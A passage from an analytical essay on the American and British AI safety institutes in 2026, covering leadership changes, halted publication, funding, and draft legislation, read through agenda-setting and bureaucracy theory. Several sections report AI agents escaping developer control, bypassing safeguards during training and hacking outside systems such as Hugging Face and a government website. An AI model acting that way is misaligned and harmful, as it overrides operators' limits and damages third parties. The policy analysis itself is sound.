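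The institute lacked a permanent director, and the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The people hired under Biden had much the same professional background, which suggests that the field of AI safety still supplied the obvious candidates under a different party. According to the Washington Post, as relayed by Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), Burns started on Monday 20 April and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Officials objected that he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration.

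Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, gave a milder version for The Daily Signal, a conservative news site. In it, the Commerce Department decided to choose someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process. The accounts differ on who made the decision and whether Burns had started the job. In both, people above the centre replaced its chosen head within days, and neither suggests that his testing plans were the reason.

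The new director, Chris Fall, was trained in neuroscience and mechanical engineering. He had worked in naval research before running the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He stayed only three months as director.

### A deleted announcement and a halt to publication

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI to test their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the models were able to do. Experts from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. Officials had renegotiated the centre's earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's instructions. Microsoft's Natasha Crampton said the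 tests would help with national security and "large-scale public safety risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Microsoft had signed a similar agreement with the British institute.

The announcement soon disappeared from the government's website. White House officials had told the centre to take it down while they finished an executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The order, which Trump signed on 2 June, gave tasks to the treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency. Some officials complained that it created a new group to do what the centre was already doing. A national security memo published around the same time mentioned security officials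 in its section on AI threats but not the centre.

Then administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. Some of their colleagues saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over model testing. The centre kept testing models internally. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about the reported halt (the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). The centre was still not publishing research in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

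The companies supported the centre. OpenAI discussed the centre's importance with officials and publicly called for giving it more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, praised the centre's testing. The alternative was a process run by security agencies, which might judge a model dangerous and slow its release. A company has good reason to prefer a civilian tester that knows the company's staff and cannot block its products. This is the clearest sign of constituency support in the centre's record, though the support protected the centre's existence better than its freedom to publish.

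### Anthropic's models go offline

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took them offline for nearly three weeks. Researchers at Amazon had raised the alarm after finding what they considered a worrying capability in Fable 5. The journalist Amrith Ramkumar said in PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that many cybersecurity experts who had seen the Amazon report thought other models could do similar things and the government had overreacted.

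A government laboratory that tests models ought to help settle this sort of dispute. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, Fall was briefed on the technical findings, and his staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, but their results had little influence. The people with influence included White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, treasury secretary Scott Bessent, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick, whose department formally imposed the controls, appears to have had less. The centre also played only a minor part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

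Other reporting describes a decision shaped by personal relations. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Wiles did not usually deal with AI policy but was receptive to Bessent's worry about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and that she helped reopen contact with Anthropic. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a White House official said "our hands were tied", and a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. Fall did hold talks with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access, according to a Politico account relayed by the Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*. Lutnick lifted the ban after saying that the company had dealt with the government's concerns.

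The episode fits poorly with the view that evidence of danger drives these decisions. Evidence did start the episode, but it came from a company, and the government's own testers had only a minor part in the debate over how to respond.

The companies' own safety documents show a similar gap. Transformer found that the documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's two models listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. This is weak evidence about the quality of the American tests, because the centre may have reported weaknesses privately and the British institute has several times its budget. It does suggest that outsiders hear much less about the American tests than about the British ones.

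### How much money the centre has

Reports give the centre's funding as either $10 million or about $15 million. Congress appropriated $10 million. The centre also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology, and spread it over two years, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. The loan is temporary, so $10 million is the better guide to what the centre can rely on.

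The regular sum matches the $10 million that Araujo and colleagues reported for 2024. When Reich said that Congress had never authorised or funded the institute, he probably meant that it had no law or budget of its own, though he did not explain how the $10 million fitted in. Transformer put the British institute's funding at almost six times the American figure. That matches the £66 million a year reported in Britain, which is $88 million at about $1.33 to the pound, or 5.9 times $15 million. It is nearly nine times the $10 million alone.

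### What the change of president altered

Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing models and doing research, as it had since its creation under Biden. Christiano was still there as head of AI safety. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has long supported AI safety research, is Transformer's main funder, so Transformer's editors may favour a body staffed by safety researchers. But the Wall Street Journal's sources also said that internal evaluations were continuing.

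| | End of 2024 | End of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Director | Elizabeth Kelly, from Biden's White House | Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official |
| Technical lead | Paul Christiano | Paul Christiano |
| Subjects | Biology, cyber attack, software and AI development, safeguards | Cyber attack, biology and chemistry; rivals' systems and competition |
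| Model assessments | Published | Halted |
| Company agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | The same two, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Regular funding | $10 million | $10 million, plus $5 million a year from a loan |

Between April and June 2026 the White House replaced the director, stopped publication and gave part of the centre's field to other officials, but it did not change the budget. None of these steps included instructions to evaluators about which tests to run. Lutnick had made the one big change in subject matter a year earlier, when he added rivals' systems.

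The evidence that the principals controlled the centre's public role is stronger than the evidence that its staff controlled the work. Lutnick told the staff to test for cyber attacks and biological weapons, which they were already doing, so political control and staff culture both predict that those tests would survive. An order to stop them would have been a real test of culture's influence. The closest case is the risk of losing control of AI, which Lutnick left out of his instructions. Christiano had worked on that problem for years, but the centre has published too little since 2025 for outsiders to tell how much effort it still devotes to it.

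Where the staff and their superiors plausibly disagreed, the superiors got their way. Researchers want colleagues to read and check their work, and Reich had hoped to use the institute as a "bully pulpit" to raise standards across the field. In May, Fall called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential, but within weeks his staff could no longer publish any. By November some of them were informally reporting to a White House office under another new name that included "Super Intelligence", according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

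The timing suggests that events partly explain the administration's decisions. It renamed the institute about four and a half months after Trump's inauguration, but took almost a year and a half to stop its reports. It stopped them after Anthropic's Mythos had shown that it could carry out serious cyber attacks, which alarmed security officials who had taken little interest in the centre before. The British institute also tested Mythos, but its government let it publish the results. Since both governments had the same evidence of danger, that difference is hard to explain without considering the people in charge.

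## The agent incidents of 2026: how the two governments responded

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped its developers' control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. Anthropic also reported that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. In September the public learned that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

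Before the 2026 incidents, loss of control was the danger on the institutes' lists that sceptics could most easily dismiss. Brookings called runaway AI "speculative" in March 2025, and that June Howard Lutnick told the American centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". The damage in 2026 was small compared with the catastrophe that safety researchers fear, but AI systems had now visibly escaped their developers' control and harmed outsiders. The news reached both governments at about the same time, and it involved companies whose models both institutes test. The second half of 2026 is therefore a better test of the competing explanations than the years before it, when each institute was mostly reacting to its own government.

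### How events set agendas

John Kingdon (1984), in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, asked why officials take up some problems and ignore others. He interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy over several years, and concluded that awareness of problems, specialists' proposals, and politics (elections, the public mood, who holds office) develop largely separately. Policy is most likely to change when someone connects all three during a short opening, which he called a policy window. A "focusing event", such as a crisis or disaster, can open one. The collapse of the Penn Central railway in 1970, for example, forced Washington to deal with railway finances. But an event rarely opens a window by itself. It has more effect if it confirms what people already suspected or if similar events follow. Officials then tend to choose proposals that have already been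 prepared.

Thomas Birkland (1997) gave the idea a stricter definition in *After Disaster*. A potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm, to a particular place or group. Officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time, which gives interested parties little time to prepare their version of the story. Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. After earthquakes, scientists and engineers pressed Congress for research and safer buildings. No comparable group pressed Congress after hurricanes, and it talked mostly about relief.

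The agent incidents fit most of this definition. They were sudden, had identifiable victims and suggested that worse harm was possible. However, the public learned much of what had happened from the laboratories, which could choose how to describe it. The safety researchers who had worked on loss of control for years, many of them inside the institutes, resemble Birkland's earthquake engineers.

*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, 1993) explains why policy can stay the same for decades and then change quickly. A small circle of officials, legislators and companies can control a subject for as long as outsiders accept the circle's view of that subject. Such a circle controlled American nuclear power in the 1950s and 1960s, when most people associated the technology with progress and cheap energy. Opponents later persuaded the public that it was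 dangerous and took their case to courts, state regulators and other committees of Congress. Utilities had already almost stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. In later work on budgets, Baumgartner and Jones found that funding for most programmes changes little from year to year, while a few gain or lose a great deal at once.

If evidence of danger sets an institute's priorities, both institutes should have shifted their focus towards loss-of-control risks after July. If principals set them, the two governments should have responded differently, each pursuing what it already wanted. If constituencies matter most, the institutes should have received what the laboratories requested on their behalf.

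### Britain: more money for the existing institute

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced plans to strengthen cyber defences with advanced AI, consider stronger legal protections and prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous systems, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026). Two pilot projects had already helped officials find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems. Narayan also confirmed that UK AISI was testing the latest models, following work with developers and the American government.

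The Budget later that month provided the money. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) sets out most of the measures below, and Professional Security (2026) reported on the unit for agent incidents.

| Measure | New money | What it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | Biological threats |
| UK AISI | £120 million | Testing and research on AI risks in general |
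| Centre for finding weaknesses in national systems | £70 million | Cyber attack |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Cyber attack |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Agents that act outside their instructions |

If these sums do not overlap, they total £455 million. Only 9% of that is for the agentic unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents like those of the summer. Biology received 36%, although none of the incidents involved it. Kingdon's account would explain this as ministers using an opening created by one problem to fund proposals for related ones. The biosecurity plan, which includes a new laboratory and medicines against priority pathogens, probably took longer to prepare than the three months between OpenAI's disclosure and the Budget.

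The Treasury said UK AISI's £120 million would keep Britain at the forefront of understanding AI's capabilities and risks, through testing, research and technical standards. It did not tie the money to any one harm, so the institute's staff keep much of their freedom to choose which harms to work on. Spread over three years, the £120 million would add £40 million a year to a budget of about £66 million, an increase of 61%. Over four years, the increase would be 45%. Baumgartner and Jones found such jumps to be unusual. But the institute's funding had been rising before any of these incidents.

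AFP's report in the Straits Times gave the laboratories' incidents and a more recent scare as background to the new money. On 22 October governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Treasury published its plans two days later, and it can hardly have worked out the sums in that time. The incidents of July and September are more plausible causes. But the Treasury's announcement justified the security measures mainly as a condition of economic growth, much as Peter Kyle had when he renamed the institute. The chancellor, John Healey, a former defence secretary, might also have favoured security spending without the incidents.

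OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had caused alarm, became partners in the government's plans. They are supporting the new biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for free use of their models. UK AISI does not receive this support, and its extra money comes from the Treasury.

Everyday harms received less. The package included £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs and industry, a subject that worries many voters, but the security measures did not mention bias. James Mackay, whose company MetaCompliance trains staff in security, told Professional Security that most of the security money was for national defence, while many cyber attacks start with human error. He has a commercial interest in the training he was recommending, but the table supports his account of how the money was divided.

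### The United States: new bodies around the centre

The Commerce Department confirmed Chris Fall's resignation as director of the American centre on 20 July, the day before OpenAI's disclosure, so the resignation was not a response to it. A department official said everyone had understood from the outset that his appointment was interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director. The department expected to name a successor within weeks, but the post was still vacant in November.

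Two days after the resignation became public, members of the House science committee questioned Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He agreed that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, said that the "loss of control at OpenAI" underscored the urgency of the centre's mission, and he put its real needs at close to $100 million a year. He had proposed that sum in June in an amendment to a bill on the centre, but had withdrawn the amendment. The attack on Hugging Face therefore gave him a new argument for a proposal he had already made, as Kingdon would have expected. The centre had received $10 million in each of the previous three fiscal years, and its annual allocation was unchanged in November.

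Other members of Congress were more worried about how the government used its power over models. On 3 August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They were concerned about the June restrictions on Anthropic and the delays to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and argued that this "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" would push customers towards Chinese models. Members also asked that month why the centre had stopped publishing its assessments, an issue Senator Ted Budd had already raised in June.

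At the end of September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to work with independent auditors and to try to ensure that their systems do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This promise concerned loss of control, and the president they made it to had called warnings about AI a "hoax". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the White House's account of a follow-up meeting on 3 December. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal controls in place by the end of January 2027. Their boards would review whether they were complying. Under this arrangement, people the companies appoint or hire do the checking, rather than the government's own testers.

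On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from NIST or the Commerce Department. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has 120 days to make recommendations, and its work covers cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how companies report breaches, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. Counted from the announcement, the 120 days end on 1 February 2027. Trump said the Force would also reach out to consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*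 (2026)). That could give people concerned with everyday harms a hearing that the centre's duties do not require.

The Justice Department then set up its own task force. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its founding memorandum targets misuse of AI by foreign states, international criminal organisations and fraudsters. This covers both rare and frequent security harms, but it focuses on people who misuse AI, whereas the incidents that had raised the alarm began with the AI systems themselves.

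### A third name and the same six duties

The American centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its first name reflected a choice to prioritise safety, and its second a choice to prioritise standards and innovation. The third came from Trump's order in late September that federal agencies write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in most official documents. The order kept the existing legal definition for the time being, so the new terms cover the same technology.

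In late November, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* listed the same six duties for the centre that Lutnick had announced in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Staff must still focus on "demonstrable risks". The examples of these risks are unchanged and do not include loss of control, although incidents involving AI agents had by then demonstrated it at real companies and at least one government.

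The centre's staff worked on loss of control anyway. In the autumn the centre, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency issued ten voluntary practices for incidents that happen while developers are training or testing models. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the incidents as ones in which agents act without instruction and undermine the limits their operators have set. The practices advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut down undesired behaviour, confirm that they have contained an agent before it resumes work, and notify the government. These incidents are small cases of loss of control, although the agencies issued the guidance as incident response.

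The incidents do not fully explain this guidance, because a political instruction and the staff's own preparations came first. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) traces the work to a White House plan of July 2025. NIST held the workshop, which had more than 400 participants, on 14 May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. It covered attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse as well as unintended actions. The incidents may have narrowed the work to agents and sped it up.

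These practices also show that the centre kept publishing some material after the June halt, which Hsiao (2026) reported on the 10th in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. The centre's page also lists its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model Z.ai released on 16 June. The halt therefore seems to have applied to American models but not to Chinese ones, or at least not to this one. National security could justify the difference, because anyone can download GLM-5.2 and a public report on it would reveal little. As a result, though, readers can see the centre's opinion of a foreign rival but not of the American companies whose agents had broken into other people's systems.

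### Two readings of a White House request

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the US centre for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre and pointed instead to the Super Intelligence Force and a study of risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

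Critics think the centre is losing its independence. They fear that political appointees could shape decisions on anything from cybersecurity to biological weapons, and that officials might change or soften the centre's findings to suit the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". The Associated Press compared the centre with the federal road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls and shares the results with the public. The fear of political interference is reasonable, because earlier in the year the White House removed one director within days and ordered staff to take down an announcement.

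Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps funding, from being closer to Trump. FEMA's history partly supports this view, since the agency did best under a director who had the president's backing. But CAISI has an acting director who also runs the rest of NIST, and its funding had not increased by the time of the report.

The centre could gain access but lose independence. Carpenter's theory of reputation suggests that losing independence would matter more in the long run, because an agency earns deference through judgements that its audiences can see. If the centre's results go only to the White House, nobody else can learn whether its judgement is good. At the December meeting, for example, officials and companies repeated the government's view that recent discoveries in cryptography by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A published technical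 assessment would let outsiders check such a claim. The best evidence for the optimistic reading would be a larger budget and a published report that embarrassed an American company.

### Evidence, principals or the laboratories

The incidents influenced what both governments talked about and some of what they did, and to that extent priorities followed the evidence of danger. Britain's agentic unit, the White House accord and the American practices on incidents all deal with systems that exceed the limits set for them. Before July, the accord's promise about unintended hacking would have been hard to imagine from an administration that regarded such warnings as a hoax.

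Britain gave its institute £120 million, while the American centre's allocation stayed at $10 million. The evidence cannot explain this difference, but political leaders' existing views of each institute explain it better. British ministers had valued UK AISI before the incidents, and they expanded it. The White House had already pushed the American centre aside, and it turned to companies, intelligence officials and prosecutors. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, the American response brought new bodies into the subject, while Britain mostly strengthened an institute already central to it.

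Part of the contrast comes from how the two countries approve spending. A British chancellor whose party has a majority in the Commons can announce a sum and expect to get it. The American centre depends on Congress for funding, and Congress rarely acts within four months. But the executive had twice found money for the centre elsewhere, and if the administration had wanted a larger centre by November, it could probably have found a few million dollars more.

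The laboratories did ask for a stronger centre. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, and by July Kratsios and senior members of both parties on the House science committee agreed. The laboratories' support is unusual by Wilson's reasoning, since he expected the few companies that bear a policy's costs to resist it. By November the centre still lacked the extra money. The laboratories had instead obtained an accord that lets them hire their own auditors, which costs the government almost nothing and binds them less than a well-funded public tester might. Their support therefore mattered most where it matched the president's existing preference for "tremendous self-policing".

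Kingdon observed that a policy window can close because officials feel they have dealt with the problem. The companies' deadlines fall on 31 December and 31 January, and the Force's term ends about a day later. If the companies report that their controls are in place, officials may conclude that the summer's problem is solved before Congress has voted to give the centre more money.

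## Fixing the mission by law or by separate bodies

Neither AI institute has a law of its own. Peter Kyle took bias out of the British institute's remit with a press release, and Howard Lutnick rewrote the American centre's duties in a statement. If an institute might neglect one kind of harm, a legislature can write its duties into a statute, so that a minister cannot change them alone, or a government can make a separate body responsible for that harm. Members of Congress have been trying to pass such a statute, while British ministers have moved towards using a separate body.

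### What the American bills would require

Jay Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363) in the U.S. House on 18 June 2026 with four co-sponsors, one of them a Democrat. A week later the House science committee approved a revised text by 29 votes to 0. The bill would establish the centre in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it inside NIST.

The revised text, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would have the director make voluntary agreements with developers. Staff would then test the developers' systems for risks to "national security or economic security", including cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They would also compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries, help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards, and work on seven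 kinds of attack on AI systems themselves, such as tampering with a model.

Much of this repeats Lutnick's instructions of June 2025. The list omits discrimination and fraud, but two clauses would let a director study them. Staff could assess "any relevant artificial intelligence system", and the director could take any other action needed to measure AI risks. A sympathetic director could therefore test for bias, but a successor could end the testing. The committee also narrowed the range of systems the work would focus on. An earlier U.S. House draft left the centre to define them by their capabilities. The committee's version covers systems with "national or economic security implications", which the director must define with the director of national intelligence and other officials.

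In February, four senators, two from each party, introduced a rival bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It gives the centre 17 functions and the milder mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI.

| Harm | House bill, as the committee approved it | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | Named | Named |
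| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Named | Named |
| Loss of control | Partly, through AI agents and autonomous AI research | Not named |
| Faked (synthetic) content | Not named | Named |
| Fraud | Not named | Only how the government could use AI against it |
| Risks to children | Proposed, then withdrawn | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Not named | Not named |

The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* lists a separate bill that would make NIST as a whole responsible for faked content, and another under which NIST would collect reports of flaws in AI systems. The committee was thus writing one body's mission into law while assigning some of the everyday harms elsewhere.

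The House Science Committee added work on loss of control almost a month before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), from Democrat George Whitesides, added autonomous AI research to the risks that staff evaluate, "as considered practicable and appropriate". The committee also accepted Bill Foster's proposal for standards on testing agents that act on their own in pursuit of a user's goal. It published text from Valerie Foushee, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, that would have added model misalignment (a model with aims its developers did not intend), sabotage by models and risks to children, but she withdrew it. Child protection has organised and sympathetic supporters, so the constituency explanation would have predicted a better result.

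The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress now provides. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to vote the money each year. Even if it voted the full amount every time, the six-year total would be $120 million, less than the £120 million (about $160 million) that Britain added to UK AISI's funding in one Budget.

Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), and offered an amendment for $100 million a year. He then withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew the right amount. Transformer gives another reason, a House rule that keeps new bills within a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, currently $20 million. Its sources say the rule blocked the amendment before it was formally introduced. That looks wrong,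 since the House Science Committee lists the amendment as offered and withdrawn, but the ceiling may well explain why Obernolte did not press for a vote. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a limit of 15 on technical experts the centre could hire on special pay. UK AISI, by comparison, has more than 100 technical staff.

The bill leaves open where the centre should sit. It allows but does not require the commerce secretary to study whether to move it from NIST to another part of the Commerce Department or make it a separate agency there, and what powers and money it would need. Some members have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State instead, because the Commerce Department's main job is economic growth, which could conflict with safety. The study provision does not cover those moves.

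### Binding later governments

The theory of McCubbins, Noll and Weingast explains why legislators write such detailed instructions. Suppose the House wants 30% of an institute's work to concern rare catastrophes, the Senate 50% and the president 70%, and each prefers whatever is closest to its own figure. They pass a law that aims at 50%, but the institute's staff drift to 65%. Both chambers would like to return to 50%, but the president is now five points from his ideal instead of 20, so he vetoes the correction. The new figure stands unless two-thirds of each chamber votes to override him. Any other figure between 30% and 70% would also stand, because moving it in either direction would make the House or the president worse off.

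A coalition that cannot count on correcting an agency later has to restrict it in advance. McCubbins and colleagues argued that it does so through procedural rules on whom staff must consult, what evidence they must produce and what they must report. These rules "stack the deck" for the groups that supported the law, and continue to do so after those groups' allies leave office.

The House bill's procedures would favour security. The centre's director would have to consult the defence, energy and homeland security secretaries and the intelligence agencies, but would only have to "seek to consult" academics, small businesses and nonprofits, as she thought appropriate. The bill does not mention the agencies that enforce civil rights or consumer law. The annual report to Congress would have to cover international competition and new capabilities that affect security, but not discrimination.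 A civil rights group that wanted the centre to test hiring tools would have no formal way to press for it.

Terry Moe objected in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that the winners do not design agencies alone. Opponents can block American legislation at so many points that they can usually demand concessions, which they use to make the agency weak. Its supporters also hamper it. Because they may lose the next election, they impose many rules that a hostile successor cannot easily change, and those rules then restrict the agency's own staff.

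OSHA was one of Moe's cases. Unions wanted the labour secretary to hold all the powers, while business and its Republican allies wanted them split up. Congress left rules and inspections with the Labor Department, put the research institute, NIOSH, in a different department, and created an independent commission to hear employers' appeals. That is why the NIOSH scientists who found illegal levels of asbestos in Texas could do no more than report them to OSHA.

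Several clauses in the House bill look like the concessions Moe described. The director would have no regulatory power. Staff could not publish information from a company without its consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. The section would expire after five years.

It is harder to show that opponents demanded these terms. They were already in the earlier draft, and nobody on the committee voted against the bill. A body that depends on voluntary access may need to promise secrecy to get it. The companies also seem comfortable with this sort of law. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic endorsed a similar bill in 2024, which the committee passed (House Science Committee, *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act*, 2024). That bill's long title referred to the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems,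 but the title of the 2026 bill contains none of those words.

The law would stop a commerce secretary from closing the centre on his own authority. It would also give the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and the right to send assessments straight to the National Security Council, which might have helped Chris Fall during the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models. But the secretary would still appoint the director, who would have no fixed term, so the White House could again force out the department's choice within days. Publishing evaluations would be optional, and the June halt could legally happen again.

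OSHA's law covers both safety and health, yet its inspectors went on working mostly on safety. Naming a harm in law obliges an agency to do something about it, but a few staff and a yearly report can satisfy that obligation. To shape daily tasks, legislators would have to set more specific requirements, such as a minimum share of the budget or number of tests a year. Neither bill sets a minimum for any harm it lists, so adding bias to either list would guarantee little work on it.

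### The bills in December 2026

Neither bill had become law by early December. H.R. 9363 belongs to a larger package that began as a draft called the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the package's parts had reached the House floor. Obernolte thought that members might combine them for a vote in December. In late November he still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress met on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The article gives the centre's funding as $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, the figure in the original draft, which suggests that the sum is not settled. The Senate bill went to the commerce committee in February, and no vote has been reported since. An earlier version passed the same committee by voice vote in 2024,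 as MeriTalk noted, but went no further.

Bills that have not passed by 3 January lapse, and their sponsors must start again. McCubbins and colleagues would expect an outgoing majority to hurry, and Republicans are about to lose both chambers. Democrats have less reason to hurry, because they could wait a few weeks and write a version that provides more money and covers more kinds of harm. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that they will press for laws on civil rights and workers' welfare as well as on the safety of advanced models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so any law that tells the centre to test for discrimination would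 probably need Donald Trump's signature.

### Dividing the goals between agencies

*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) argues that agencies with several goals systematically neglect those that are hard to measure and conflict with their main work. A forest manager can report the timber she sold more easily than the wildlife she protected. Legislators can give the neglected goal to a different agency, or keep it where it is and let an outside agency comment on decisions or block them. American dam licensing resembles the second option, since the energy regulator issues the license but fisheries agencies can require passages for fish. None of these arrangements removes the conflict between goals. Somebody still has to decide how much electricity to give up to protect salmon, and if the agencies disagree, the question goes to the courts, the president or Congress.

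The two-task model of safety and disease at OSHA gives a rough idea of what separation can achieve. With error variances of 0.25 for safety and 4 for disease, two officials who each did both tasks would together put 1.28 units of effort into safety and 0.06 into disease. If one worked only on safety and the other only on disease, each would get a reward weight of 1/(1 + variance) and would therefore put in 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. Effort on disease would triple with the same number of staff, while effort on safety would fall by more than a third. The disease specialist would still do much less than her colleague, because separation does not make her work easier to measure.

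Britain tried separate bodies in financial regulation. After the banking crisis exposed the FSA's neglect of prudential work, Parliament replaced it in April 2013 with two regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how firms treat their customers and supervises the soundness of thousands of smaller firms. Because the two regulators' goals might conflict, the law requires them to coordinate. It also lets the prudential regulator stop the FCA from taking an action that could cause a bank to fail in a disorderly way, so Parliament decided in advance which goal takes priority in an emergency.

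The evidence that this worked is mixed. Large British banks now hold far more capital than in 2007, and none has failed since the split. But international rules raised capital requirements in many countries at about the same time, including countries that kept a single regulator, so the split does not explain all of the improvement. Results elsewhere are also mixed. The Netherlands had separated the two jobs in 2002, but its government still had to rescue several of its largest financial companies in 2008. Australia separated them in 1998, and its banks came through the crisis well, helped by an economy that avoided recession.

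Separation did not guarantee good work on the everyday harm. The FCA did not have to supervise the big banks' capital, yet it still missed a large consumer fraud scandal because its staff defined their task too narrowly. London Capital & Finance, a company that sold high-risk "mini-bonds" to small savers, collapsed in January 2019 owing about £237 million to more than 11,000 people. Dame Elizabeth Gloster's independent investigation found in 2020 that the FCA had not supervised it effectively. The FCA had authorised the company, but the bonds fell outside its rules, and staff repeatedly treated warnings about them as outside their responsibility.

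So the case for the split rests mostly on the narrower point that prudential supervisors no longer have to compete for staff and attention with colleagues who handle complaints. The FSA's history supports this point. The change is a gain where one goal had crowded out the other, but it doesn't prove that the split led to better results.

### Britain's new division of AI work

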